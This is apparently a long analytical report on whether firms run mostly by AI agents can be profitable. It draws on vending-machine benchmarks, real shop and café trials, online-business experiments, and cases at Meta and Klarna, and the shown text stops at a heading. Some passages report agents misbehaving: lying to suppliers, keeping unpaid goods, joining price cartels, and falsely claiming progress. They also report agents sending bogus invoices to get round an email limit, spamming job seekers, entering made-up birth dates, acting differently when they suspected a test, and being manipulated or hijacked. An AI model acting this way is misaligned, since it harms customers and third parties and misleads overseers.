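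The ability to copy AI workers matters most to a company's profits. A company with one excellent engineer can't hire a thousand more like her, and training another takes years. If the engineer is an AI, the company pays to develop the skill once, then pays only for the computing power to run each additional copy. It could also copy a whole team that already works well together.

The other two advantages Patel describes are that all the copies can pool what they learn and that a central leader can direct the company much more closely. A human chief executive has 24 hours in a day and sees the company mostly through summaries. An automated firm could use a lot of computing power to run a central model that reads far more of what happens and directs every department itself.

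The argument is about firms with human-level AI, and its first step fails without it because copying an agent multiplies only the skill it already has. Every model that Hong tested fell short of a human employee. If an agent can't learn the job, a thousand copies of it will all be as inexperienced as a new hire. Patel's animated version of the essay, *What will automated firms look like?*, is a fair example of the stage in between, because Google's Veo 2 generated all the video and a human team put the film together.

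### Who would keep the savings

Even if copying works, rivals can rent the same agents. In the example above, suppose a competitor that also needs ten minutes of oversight cuts its price to $3,000. Both firms then make $300, less than the human firm made before, and customers get the rest of the saving. A firm that needs 30 minutes loses $1,200 at that price, even though it costs far less to run than a human firm.

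To stay profitable, a firm would need something its rivals can't rent, such as loyal clients, private data or a faster way of checking work. The first firms to use agents well might also earn high profits for a while.

A simulation by Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents on running businesses, gives a rough idea of how competition affects an agent's earnings. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three models each ran a vending machine alone for a simulated year, then ran machines side by side at one location. GPT-6 Sol's average final balance fell 27%, from $14,428 alone to $10,530 against the others. Grok 4.7's fell 25% and Claude Opus 5.5's fell 12%. The models shared customers as well as undercutting one another, so the falls can't be attributed to lower prices alone.

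Agents could protect their margins by colluding, which is usually illegal. In earlier games of the same kind, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel all six times. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time.

Using one model for everything also makes losses occur together. Suppose each of the bookkeeping practice's forty clients has a one-in-twenty chance each month of an undetected error that costs $800 to fix. The practice then spends an average of $1,600 a month on errors. If the errors are independent, it seldom has more than five in a month. If they all come from the same flaw in the model, it has none in most months, but about one month in twenty it has forty and must spend $32,000. That is almost three months' revenue at $300 a client, and could bankrupt a small firm that is profitable on average.

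A firm also cannot hand its legal responsibility to an agent. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), about an AI-run café in Stockholm, quotes an academic at the city's KTH Royal Institute of Technology who asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Under current law, some person or company is responsible, and will want to check what the agent does or insure against it. In the speculative scenario *Looking back from 2041*, the first corporations without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks, and have human boards.

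### Simulated companies

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one of the first tests of agents as office staff in 2024. Their simulated software company, TheAgentCompany, had internal websites, colleagues played by AI, and 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and personnel. The best agent at release completed 24% of the tasks. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. The test is now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. It also had no customers or prices, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the company could make money.

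In Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers overcharge, swap goods or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time.

By September 2026 the best models made a clear profit here, even after paying for their own tokens:

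| Model | Final balance | Model cost | Profit after model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

The last column subtracts the $500 starting money. Astra costs almost eight times as much as Sol and ends only $381 ahead.

The simulation leaves out the main human job, restocking the machine, which the agent does with a software command. If a real person visited for two hours twice a week at $25 an hour, wages would cost $5,200 a year. All three models would still make money, but Opus 5.5 would be left with only about $3,000. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach a balance of about $63,000, four times Astra's.

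Some of the simulated profit came from conduct that could drive away a real business's suppliers. After its supplier refused a discount, Opus 5.5 told a rival supplier that it already paid the discounted prices it had requested, and the rival matched them. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. But agents don't have to cheat to do well, since Astra had the highest score and never lied.

A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that the business is a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about the benchmark and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. The model placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth. Its score is probably a poor guide to how it would run a real vending machine.

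### Vending machines in real offices

Anthropic tried the same business with real money. In the first phase of Project Vend, which it reported in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius had a notes tool, web search, control over prices and a Slack channel for talking to customers. Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

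Claudius was good at finding unusual products, including Dutch specialties that employees asked for. But it lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply. Anthropic's *Project Vend* concludes that the company "would not hire Claudius" to run office vending machines, though the company saw ways to fix most of the failures.

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic also gave Claudius customer-management software and a view of its stock. According to AllMind's *Project Vend*, Anthropic added two more agents, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a merchandise designer called Clothius. Loss-making weeks became much rarer. Anthropic credits changes to the setup with steadying the business, but it changed the models, tools and organization at the same time, so it is impossible to tell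 from the results which mattered most.

The Decoder reports that the agent was still easy to manipulate and still made legal errors. In a separate trial, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI vending machine to give away its entire stock and drove it into bankruptcy, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent that can make a profit from ordinary customers may still go bankrupt if a few people try to manipulate it.

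These machines operated under unusually easy conditions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, where the customers were already in the building. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while Andon Labs staff restocked the machines for a fee. Total sales had just passed $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine. With sales that small, a bill for model use like Astra's $810 could turn a profit into a loss.

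### A shop and a café

Agents running larger premises have so far failed to make a profit because of rent and wages. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, and a café in Stockholm run by one called Mona. In such businesses, according to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive, and others under it handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries. People still serve the customers but make none of the business decisions.

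That makes both places poor examples of a mostly-agent firm. If two baristas work all day and an agent does the ordering, people still work most of the hours. The trials test whether an agent can do a manager's job.

Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that the shop started with $100,000 and a three-year lease. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired employees. Blooloop reports that Luna also chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. It stocked games, tote bags and books about AI, and it ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the attendance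 policy it had written and needed a reminder.

Mona set up the café well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But it handled daily ordering badly. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists orders for 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, because Mona could no longer take old orders into account once they dropped out of it. Patel's central model would need a much better memory than Mona's.

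In about its first month, the café sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, much of it on one-time setup. By November the novelty had worn off. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

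Cheaper tokens wouldn't make the café profitable. If a typical purchase is $8, nine purchases bring in $72, which wouldn't pay one barista for a full day. The token bill is so high relative to sales mainly because the café has so few customers. A busy café could spread the cost of an AI manager over hundreds of purchases.

*Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that Andon Labs expects both places to become profitable eventually and says they improve with each new model. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. If that is right, the company could rationally keep the shop open at a loss, and its survival would be weak evidence that agents can run shops.

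### Businesses that agents ran online

Online businesses are a fairer test, because agents can do nearly all the work and there is no shop to rent. The journalist Evan Ratliff made an early attempt in 2025 with HurumoAI, a startup whose other executives and employees were agents with names, email addresses and voices. The agents claimed progress they hadn't made. After a passing remark about a company outing, they sent one another more than 150 messages planning it, until their prepaid credit ran out. With a good deal of human help, the company had a working prototype within about three months, but it was still far from making a profit.

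In 2026 Bottleneck Labs, which studies agents in real businesses, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an existing phone app, $350 and 24 hours. According to the lab's report, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent made useful improvements to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue, and the experiment lost $447. The agent spent only $99.50 of its cash, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

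The company then gave seven models $300 each, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) records 2,797 emails, 11 genuine visitors and no revenue from customers. The models cost about $2,800 to run, or $400 each, which was more than the $300 each had to invest.

When honest selling failed, some of the agents turned to bogus invoices and spam. Qwen 3.8 reached its email limit and began sending invoices instead, because the payment company would deliver those itself. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them so many advertisements that one complained there. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled the invoices. Without that oversight, an owner could have faced lawsuits for many times the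 $300 at stake.

On 30 November, Andon Labs began a larger trial with newer models. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. They had bank accounts and web hosting, and could create more agents. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
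|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* all lost money, a combined $2,742 before the cost of running the models. The ranking rewards inactivity, since the smallest loss, $18, was for a business that sold nothing, and the largest, $503, was for one that sold two orders of same-day funeral programs. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally.

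Fable's result is the most encouraging. It sold real products, including energy-code reports for builders, to customers who came through Google ads. About 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same advertising and average sale, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640, and the combined loss on its five businesses would have fallen from $1,013 to about $70, not counting the extra cost of filling the orders or the cost of the model.

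Few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either, and the trial ran just before Christmas, when demand is unusual. It therefore can't show whether any of the businesses would have made a profit over a year. It does suggest that the agents' main problem was finding customers at a reasonable cost. The example of 100 hours' work assumes that somebody has already found the customers.

Andon Labs allowed no human help, but Astra still requested human help 21 times and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Neon acted more independently, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. For now, an owner who wants agents to open accounts lawfully will probably have to do some of the work personally.

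### Very small companies with large revenue

Some companies already have large sales and almost no employees. In April 2026, The New York Times reported that Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, had two employees, the founder and his brother, and had made $401 million in sales in 2025. AI helped produce its software and advertising and answer customers. Outside companies supplied the doctors, pharmacies and shipping. Medvi was reportedly profitable, but it is probably not a mostly-agent firm if the hours worked by people at those outside companies are counted.

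Base44 has a better claim to have made money from AI itself, because customers were paying for what the models produced. Maor Shlomo built it largely alone as a service that turns a written description into working software, and sold it to the website company Wix for $80 million in June 2025. The month before, it made a profit of $189,000 after paying for its models. By then it had eight employees. Shlomo and his staff built and ran the company, so it shows that a small team can resell AI at a profit, but not that agents can replace the team.

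Large revenue also doesn't guarantee a profit after paying for models. Harvey, a much bigger company that sells AI to lawyers, had a gross margin of about 50%, meaning that each dollar of sales cost it about 50 cents to provide. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that model costs drove the margin down to about minus 50% by June, or about $1.50 in costs per dollar of sales. The margin became positive again after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, a cheaper Chinese model. Kimi K3's weights are free to download, so Harvey's competitors can also build on it.

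## Why do companies change slowly, and can new ones avoid the delay?

Companies change slowly because they gain little from a new technology until they reorganize their work around it, and they have to keep serving customers while they do. A new firm can skip the reorganization, but it has to win customers from established firms, which has often taken more than a decade in earlier changes of technology.

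### Forty years to electrify the factory

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David made the best-known case that companies change slowly. He compared computers, which had so far done little for measured productivity, with electric power. Edison's first generating stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not reach half until about 1920.

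Most of the delay came from the way factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them near the engine. Many early buyers of electric motors put one where the engine had been and kept the shafts, which changed little. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light single-story factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest.

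The owners who waited to switch to electricity had good reason to, because their old factories still worked and tearing them down would have cost more than it saved. The first industries to use electricity well were growing fast and building new factories anyway. This is the best historical support for the idea that new firms will use agents better than old ones.

The delay will probably be shorter than forty years for office work. A bookkeeping practice can rent an agent over the internet immediately, without replacing a building. But it can still make the factory owners' mistake by giving each bookkeeper an agent while keeping every handover, approval and deadline it designed for people.

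#### Why the gains are hard to see at first

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the usual pattern the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a major technology spends heavily on investments such as new procedures and training, which its accounts do not count as output. Its measured productivity dips, then rises once those investments begin to increase output.

Suppose the bookkeeping practice pays for 400 hours of work a month. For six months, its staff spend 80 of those hours each month writing down what they know about clients and redesigning the monthly routine. Output per paid hour falls by 20%, and anyone who measured it then would conclude that AI had made the practice less productive. If the same staff can afterwards do work each month that would previously have taken 500 hours, the practice recovers the 480 hours in about five months.

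The three economists estimated that counting this kind of investment in computers and software would raise the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure. But a J-curve looks like a failed investment until it turns upward, so a manager cannot use the theory to predict whether a disappointing first year will lead to a good third year.

#### Invention, products and adoption

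In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three steps that forecasts often treat as one: inventing better AI methods, building products from them, and getting people and organizations to use those products. A laboratory can speed up the first step without doing much to speed up the third. They cite August 2024, when 40% of American adults had used generative AI but used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours.

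Companies and their staff use AI far more now, but this won't have much effect on who does the work until somebody changes how the work is done.

### Would a drop-in worker need any of this?

Aschenbrenner accepts that ordinary AI tools take a lot of tedious work to integrate, but argues that a true drop-in worker would not. Companies could onboard it as they already do remote employees, by creating an account, granting access to files, introducing it to the team and assigning work.

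Aschenbrenner also expected drop-in AI workers to arrive before companies had finished integrating weaker agents. Businesses would then skip much of the integration work, and the economic effect of AI would jump instead of rising smoothly. If he is right, slow progress with the tools of 2024 to 2026 is weak evidence of how companies will use drop-in workers.

The argument that drop-in AI workers let a company avoid reorganizing is strong for the first few agents. A practice that can absorb one new bookkeeper can absorb one very good agent. Adding the equivalent of a hundred employees in a month is different, even if all of them are excellent, because people still have to review and approve their work and decide what is worth doing. Those people would need a new way of working, so the company would have to reorganize after all.

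### Meta's plan to shrink teams by up to 60%

Meta tried to carry out such a reorganization in a single year. Reuters revealed the plan in August 2026 in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and his deputies drew up the plan that January and called it Project OT, for "Organization Transformation". Agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would oversee the agents. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60% in two waves, in May and November.

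Meta modeled its planned reorganization on AI startups. Product teams of 10 to 20 specialists would become "pods" of three to five people, all titled "builder", according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* (2026), which draws on the Reuters investigation. Meta would remove layers of middle management, and each unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people. At least 11 units had pods by June.

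Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave of layoffs on the night of 19 May. The first wave came hours later, on 20 May, when Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its staff. It moved another 7,000 into AI roles that week. Meta confirmed the 60% figure but said it applied only to scenarios for certain teams. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* also reports Meta's claim that those scenarios always included the option of moving people to other work.

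#### More code, but not many more features

In June, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36%.

A 36% increase in one year would be remarkable at an ordinary company, though most accounts treat it as a disappointment. If agents produced the whole increase, Meta could have released as many features as the year before with about 26% fewer people. The gain could have justified a large layoff, but one much smaller than the most drastic Meta considered. A team that loses 60% of its members needs each remaining person to produce 2.5 times as much to maintain its output.

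Even the 26% is probably too high, because some of the extra work went into repairing damage. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose 70%. An internal post in April warned of agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". In June, hackers used Meta's new AI support bot to take over well-known Instagram accounts. They only had to ask the bot to replace the email address on an account, according to *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers (Gergely, 2026).

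The comparison between 220% and 36% is also inexact. The 220% figure covers internal systems, where many useful changes never appear as a feature, and agents may split their work into more, smaller changes than people do. The numbers are consistent with review and product decisions having become the bottleneck, but they do not prove it.

#### What the smaller teams lost

Some Meta teams shrank by 30–40% and struggled to cope. Gergely spoke to teams that had lost key engineers when Meta reassigned them to prepare data for AI training. Those engineers knew things about their teams' systems that nobody else did. Agents could not supply that knowledge, for the same reasons that job context is hard to learn.

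Small teams also have few people to cover absences. Gergely says a healthy on-call rota for urgent faults needs at least six engineers, which is more than a whole pod. If three members of a five-person pod are ill, on vacation or at an appointment, the other two have to do everything. Agents can take on more of the routine work during such a week, but a person still has to take responsibility for a serious outage at night.

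Meta's retreat is weaker evidence about agents than the headlines suggest, because Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. The agents had disappointed, but employees were also in revolt, and some investors doubted that Meta's spending on AI was paying off. The share of staff with a favorable view of the company fell from 74% to 55% in its internal survey. Many believed they were training their replacements, because Meta had installed software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse clicks to teach agents how to use computers.

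In July, Zuckerberg told staff that agents had improved more slowly over the previous four months than he had expected, and predicted benefits within another three to six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later, so the plan may have failed partly because Meta tried it a year too early. Better agents would cause fewer incidents, but Meta would still lack the engineers who knew how the old systems worked.

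### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, started with a narrower kind of work, customer service, where it wanted to cut costs and grow without hiring. Fortune (2024) reported Klarna's claim that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time staff. By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna had raised its estimate to 853 staff and said the chatbot had saved it $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive.

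The bot mostly took over simple, repetitive questions. Gergely tried it in 2024 and found that it recited Klarna's documents accurately and soon passed him to a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, said that customers complained of generic answers to complicated questions and that Klarna had laid off service staff who knew the business well. Klarna says customers are as satisfied with the bot as with its human agents, based on its own measurements, many of which it published while preparing to go public.

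In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that putting too much weight on cost had led to "lower quality" and promised that customers could always reach a person. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the company's new customer service program had only two freelance agents at that point, and that Klarna still did not replace other employees who left. The program was partly meant to replace some of the thousands of people who served Klarna's customers through outside companies, according to an earlier article in Customer Experience Dive. Many news outlets nevertheless presented Siemiatkowski's statements as a retreat from AI. Klarna later began recruiting its own customers to answer questions part-time. Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, quotes Siemiatkowski as saying that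 satisfaction scores were "through the roof".

#### Did it save money?

Leggett wondered how much of the claimed saving was meant to make Klarna look good before it went public. Customer Experience Dive points out that Klarna's spending on customer service and operations still rose 19% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, from $42 million to $50 million. The number of active customers rose 32%, however, so quarterly spending per customer fell about 10%, from 49 cents to 44 cents. That improvement is real but modest for a bot that supposedly does the work of 853 people, though the figure includes other operations, which may have hidden a larger saving.

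Klarna's headcount has fallen more sharply. Klarna (2026) reported in February that it had 49% fewer employees than in late 2022, while its revenue had grown 104%. Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski credits AI with letting the company avoid replacing the roughly 20% of staff who leave each year. If a company loses 20% of its staff every year for three years and hires nobody, 51% remain. Attrition alone could therefore explain almost the whole fall, although Klarna also laid people off.

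The chatbot cannot directly explain much of the fall in Klarna's headcount, because that count excludes people at outside companies. Klarna is also not reliably profitable, despite its smaller staff and higher revenue. Klarna (2026) reported a net loss of $65 million for the third quarter of 2026, although this was $30 million smaller than the loss a year earlier.

Attrition is gentler than Meta's method and gives people time to pass on what they know, but it is slow. At 20% a year, a company needs about three years to halve its staff and more than ten to shrink by 90%. A company with lower turnover would need longer.

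### IgniteTech replaced people with other people

In early 2023, Eric Vaughan, the chief executive of the business software company IgniteTech, decided that everything the company did should revolve around generative AI. Within a year it had replaced nearly 80% of its employees, according to headcount figures that Fortune (2025) reviewed. It replaced them with other people, so it does not belong in the lists of companies that replaced their staff with AI, where it often appears.

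Futurism points out that Vaughan dismissed the employees because they did not share his enthusiasm for AI, not to automate their jobs. The published accounts do not identify any work that agents took over from the people who left. Vaughan says he would make the same decision again, but he is not a neutral judge, and no similar company that kept its staff is available for comparison.

The case is still evidence that employees can resist strongly, or at least that an executive can believe they do. Vaughan thinks resistance is a bigger obstacle than skills or spending. Another speaker at a conference that Fortune (2026) covered blamed neglect, citing a Deloitte study in which companies spent 93% of their AI budgets on technology and 7% on helping staff adopt it. If the J-curve is right, most of the later gains should come from the 7%. However, such budgets may leave out the hours employees spend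 learning on their own, so the true imbalance is probably smaller.

### What executives report

Three famous companies are a poor sample, and the broadest survey evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 34836), which surveyed thousands of senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. In the revised version, 78% of firms use AI, but executives report that it had almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years.

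David's history and the J-curve would both predict wide use of AI with no visible change in staffing in the early years. The same pattern would also appear if AI were useful but could not replace many people, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. "Using AI" includes a company where a few people draft emails with a chatbot, and agents were much weaker for most of the three years. A net figure can also hide cuts at some firms behind hiring at others.

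The executives expected AI to have more effect over the next three years. In the paper's first version, from February 2026, they predicted on average that it would reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4%. That employment reduction is less than one job at a company with 100 employees. These forecasts come from people who decide how many staff to hire, so they deserve more weight than an outsider's guess. But the executives had little experience of agents that could work for hours, and a forecast based on today's tools will be wrong if the tools improve quickly.

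Disappointing projects may explain some of companies' caution. Ivanova cites a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, who reported that only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the expected return and 16% had spread across the whole company. Almost two thirds of the executives said that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the benefits.

Companies that already work remotely may change faster than average. Gregor Schubert, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, found in *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2025) that firms that took up remote work during the pandemic were more likely to adopt generative AI later. Remote work forces a company to put files online, hold discussions in writing and judge people by what they deliver, and AI agents need all three. The employers with the most jobs that agents could fill are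 therefore also likely to integrate them most easily.

### Can new firms avoid the delay?

A new firm has no old procedures to replace and no staff who fear for their jobs. It can hire four people who want to direct agents, record every client call from the first day and design its checks around the mistakes agents make. Gergely thinks Meta was right that engineering teams at startups are getting much smaller, but points out that those companies are staying small as their business grows, while Meta was trying to shrink through layoffs.

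This advantage is real, and David's growing industries had it too, but it applies only to work inside the firm. A new firm still has to find customers, which was the main difficulty for the online businesses that agents ran, and customers have their own reasons for changing slowly. The café's owner may not want to hand two years of accounts to a company that opened last month, even for a lower fee.

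Earlier entrants give a rough idea of how long this takes.

| Entrant | Started | What happened to incumbents | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2004 | Myspace lost its lead in 2008 | 4 years |
| Netflix | 1998 | Blockbuster, a chain of video rental shops, went bankrupt in 2010 | 12 years |
| Amazon | 1995 | Borders, a chain of bookshops, went bankrupt in 2011 | 16 years |
| Nucor, a steelmaker that melts scrap in electric furnaces | 1969 | Electric furnaces made half of US steel by the early 2000s | More than 30 years |

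Facebook's success against Myspace is the most encouraging case for new firms, but also the least relevant. Myspace was only about six months older, so it was hardly an established company, and both were websites that were free to join. Myspace had about twice as many employees, and one of its founders blamed its decline on trying to build every feature instead of a few good ones. That explanation supports the case for small, focused teams but has little to do with a change of technology.

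The table also includes only companies that succeeded. Many entrants with a newer technology fail or sell to the incumbent they hoped to replace, so the typical wait is longer than those listed. But Amazon needed warehouses and Nucor needed steel mills, while a firm that rents agents can add capacity in minutes.

If bookkeeping practices staffed mostly by AI agents held 1% of the market and doubled their share every year, they would reach half of it in a little under six years. If their share grew by 50% a year, which is still very fast for a service that depends on trust, they would need almost ten.

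At Klarna's rate of attrition, an established practice could halve its staff in three years without replacing people who leave. If agents became good enough to do the work, old firms could therefore have them doing most of it before new firms had taken much of the market. The old firms already have the clients, records and licenses, and they can rent the same agents as the new ones. Blockbuster, by contrast, had thousands of shops that lost their value when customers stopped visiting.

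Established firms may still have a financial reason to hold back. A practice that bills by the hour loses revenue when agents cut the hours, whereas a new one can charge a fixed monthly price and keep the savings. The old practice's partners may also prefer to leave things as they are until they retire. In that case, the new firm's best route may be to buy the practice. It would immediately get forty clients and years of records, but also the staff and procedures it had hoped to do without.

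## Which measurements would show that such companies are becoming viable?

The most convincing evidence would be a group of new firms that make a profit for at least two years while agents do most of the work. That evidence will come late, because such firms need capable agents, then customers, then time to show sustained profits. Other measurements should change sooner, and some already have. The best agent's success rate on freelance projects more than doubled between July and November 2026, but employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was still growing in the latest data.

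The table lists the indicators in the order they should move. Its thresholds are the author's own proposals.

| Indicator and what it measures | Latest reading | Would support the forecasts | Would count against them | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate: share of freelance projects on which human judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's | 41.3%, November 2026 | Above 80% by the end of 2027 | Below 60% by then | The projects have full briefs and no client contact |
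| Cost per accepted deliverable: all spending on agents, checking and redone work, per usable piece | Roughly $385, against an average human price of $633 | Below half the human price | Above 80% of it | It leaves out harm from errors nobody caught |
| Oversight time: human minutes per agent-hour | At most about 19 minutes at OpenAI | Below 10 minutes in ordinary office work | Still above 30 minutes | Staff may simply stop checking |
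| Contracts paid by result: whether sellers charge only for accepted work | No regular public figure | Sellers accept whole projects on these terms and profit | Sellers go back to charging for usage | The seller may decide what counts as success |
| Insurance for agents' errors: price and terms of cover | No regular public figure | Cover without a person checking every piece | Policies exclude agents' errors | A policy may exclude one flaw that affects many clients |
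| Renewals: share of customers who stay for another year at full price | No regular public figure | Above 80% | Below 50% | Leaving may be too much trouble |
| Freelance platforms: prices and volumes for the same kinds of job | Larger budgets for AI-related projects | Spending halves in the categories that suit agents by the end of 2028 | It falls by less than 10% | Average prices rise when cheap jobs disappear |
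| Outsourcing companies: revenue and staff | No figure that isolates work lost to agents | Revenue falls while clients' workloads hold steady | Revenue and staff both grow | Outsourcers can use agents themselves |
| Profitable new firms with few staff and few contractors | None in the public trials | 20 firms in three industries, each profitable for two years | Only isolated cases by the end of 2030 | Freelancers may do the work |
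| New-business data: size and market share of new firms | No figure that identifies mostly-agent firms | Such firms hold 1% of a market by the end of 2030 | New firms hire as many people as before | Many registered firms never trade |
| Pay and employment in jobs done remotely | Up 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations, but down 3.8% among workers aged 22–25 | Employment falls 10% by the end of 2030, across age groups | It keeps growing | Recessions and changes in remote hiring have similar effects |

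### Success rate, cost and oversight

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the newest Remote Labor Index scores, from a comparison that Anthropic published on 9 November. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects, Claude Opus 5.5 on about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra on about 20.8%. If all three attempted the full 240 projects, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 99, and its true success rate is probably between 35% and 48%.

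Progress since July has been faster than the earlier trend implied. If the odds of success had kept growing as they did between October 2025 and July 2026, the success rate would have reached about 29% by early November. But one model accounts for the difference, since the next best has about half its success rate.

The odds rose about 27-fold in a little over a year. Another sixfold rise by the end of 2027 would bring the automation rate to 81%, so a threshold of 80% allows for a considerable slowdown. If the odds only doubled, the rate would be 58%, so the lower threshold is 60%. A threshold near 100% would be too strict, because a second human professional would not always match the first one's work either.

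Even a score of 80% would be weak evidence that an agent can hold a job, because Fable 5.2 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees when Hong tested it.

#### What an accepted piece of work costs

Suppose Fable 5.2 spends $150 per project, the limit set for Fable 5, and a person checks each result for 11 minutes at $50 an hour. Each attempt costs about $159, and each accepted project costs $385, down from about $1,006 for Fable 5. The $385 is well below the average human price of $633 but well above the median of $200. If most of Fable 5.2's successes are on cheap projects, using it could still lose money.

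Two agents can cost nearly the same per accepted project but save a client very different amounts. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2. If Opus 5.5 used as many tokens as Fable 5.2, each accepted project would cost about $394. But a client who tried Opus 5.5 first on every project would save only about $51 a project on average, compared with $102 for Fable 5.2, because Opus 5.5 leaves more of the work to freelancers.

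Published costs are usually per attempt, which makes agents look cheaper than they are. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable 5.2 at its "High" effort setting cost an average of $6.72 a task. Its best reported score was 49.1%. If that is the share of changes good enough to merge, each usable change cost at least about $14 before anyone reviewed it. Spending more doesn't always raise the score. At maximum effort, the average cost rose to $44.70, but the score was lower than at the next-highest setting.

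The threshold of half the human price comes from the earlier example of a firm that sells 100 hours of work for $6,500, has fixed costs of $1,000 and still needs people for ten of the hours. Suppose the firm cuts its price by 20%, to $5,200, to win customers. If the agents' 90 hours, including checking, cost half as much as human work, the firm makes a profit of $1,450. If they cost 80% as much, the profit is $100, which one bad month could erase.

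#### How much human time agents need

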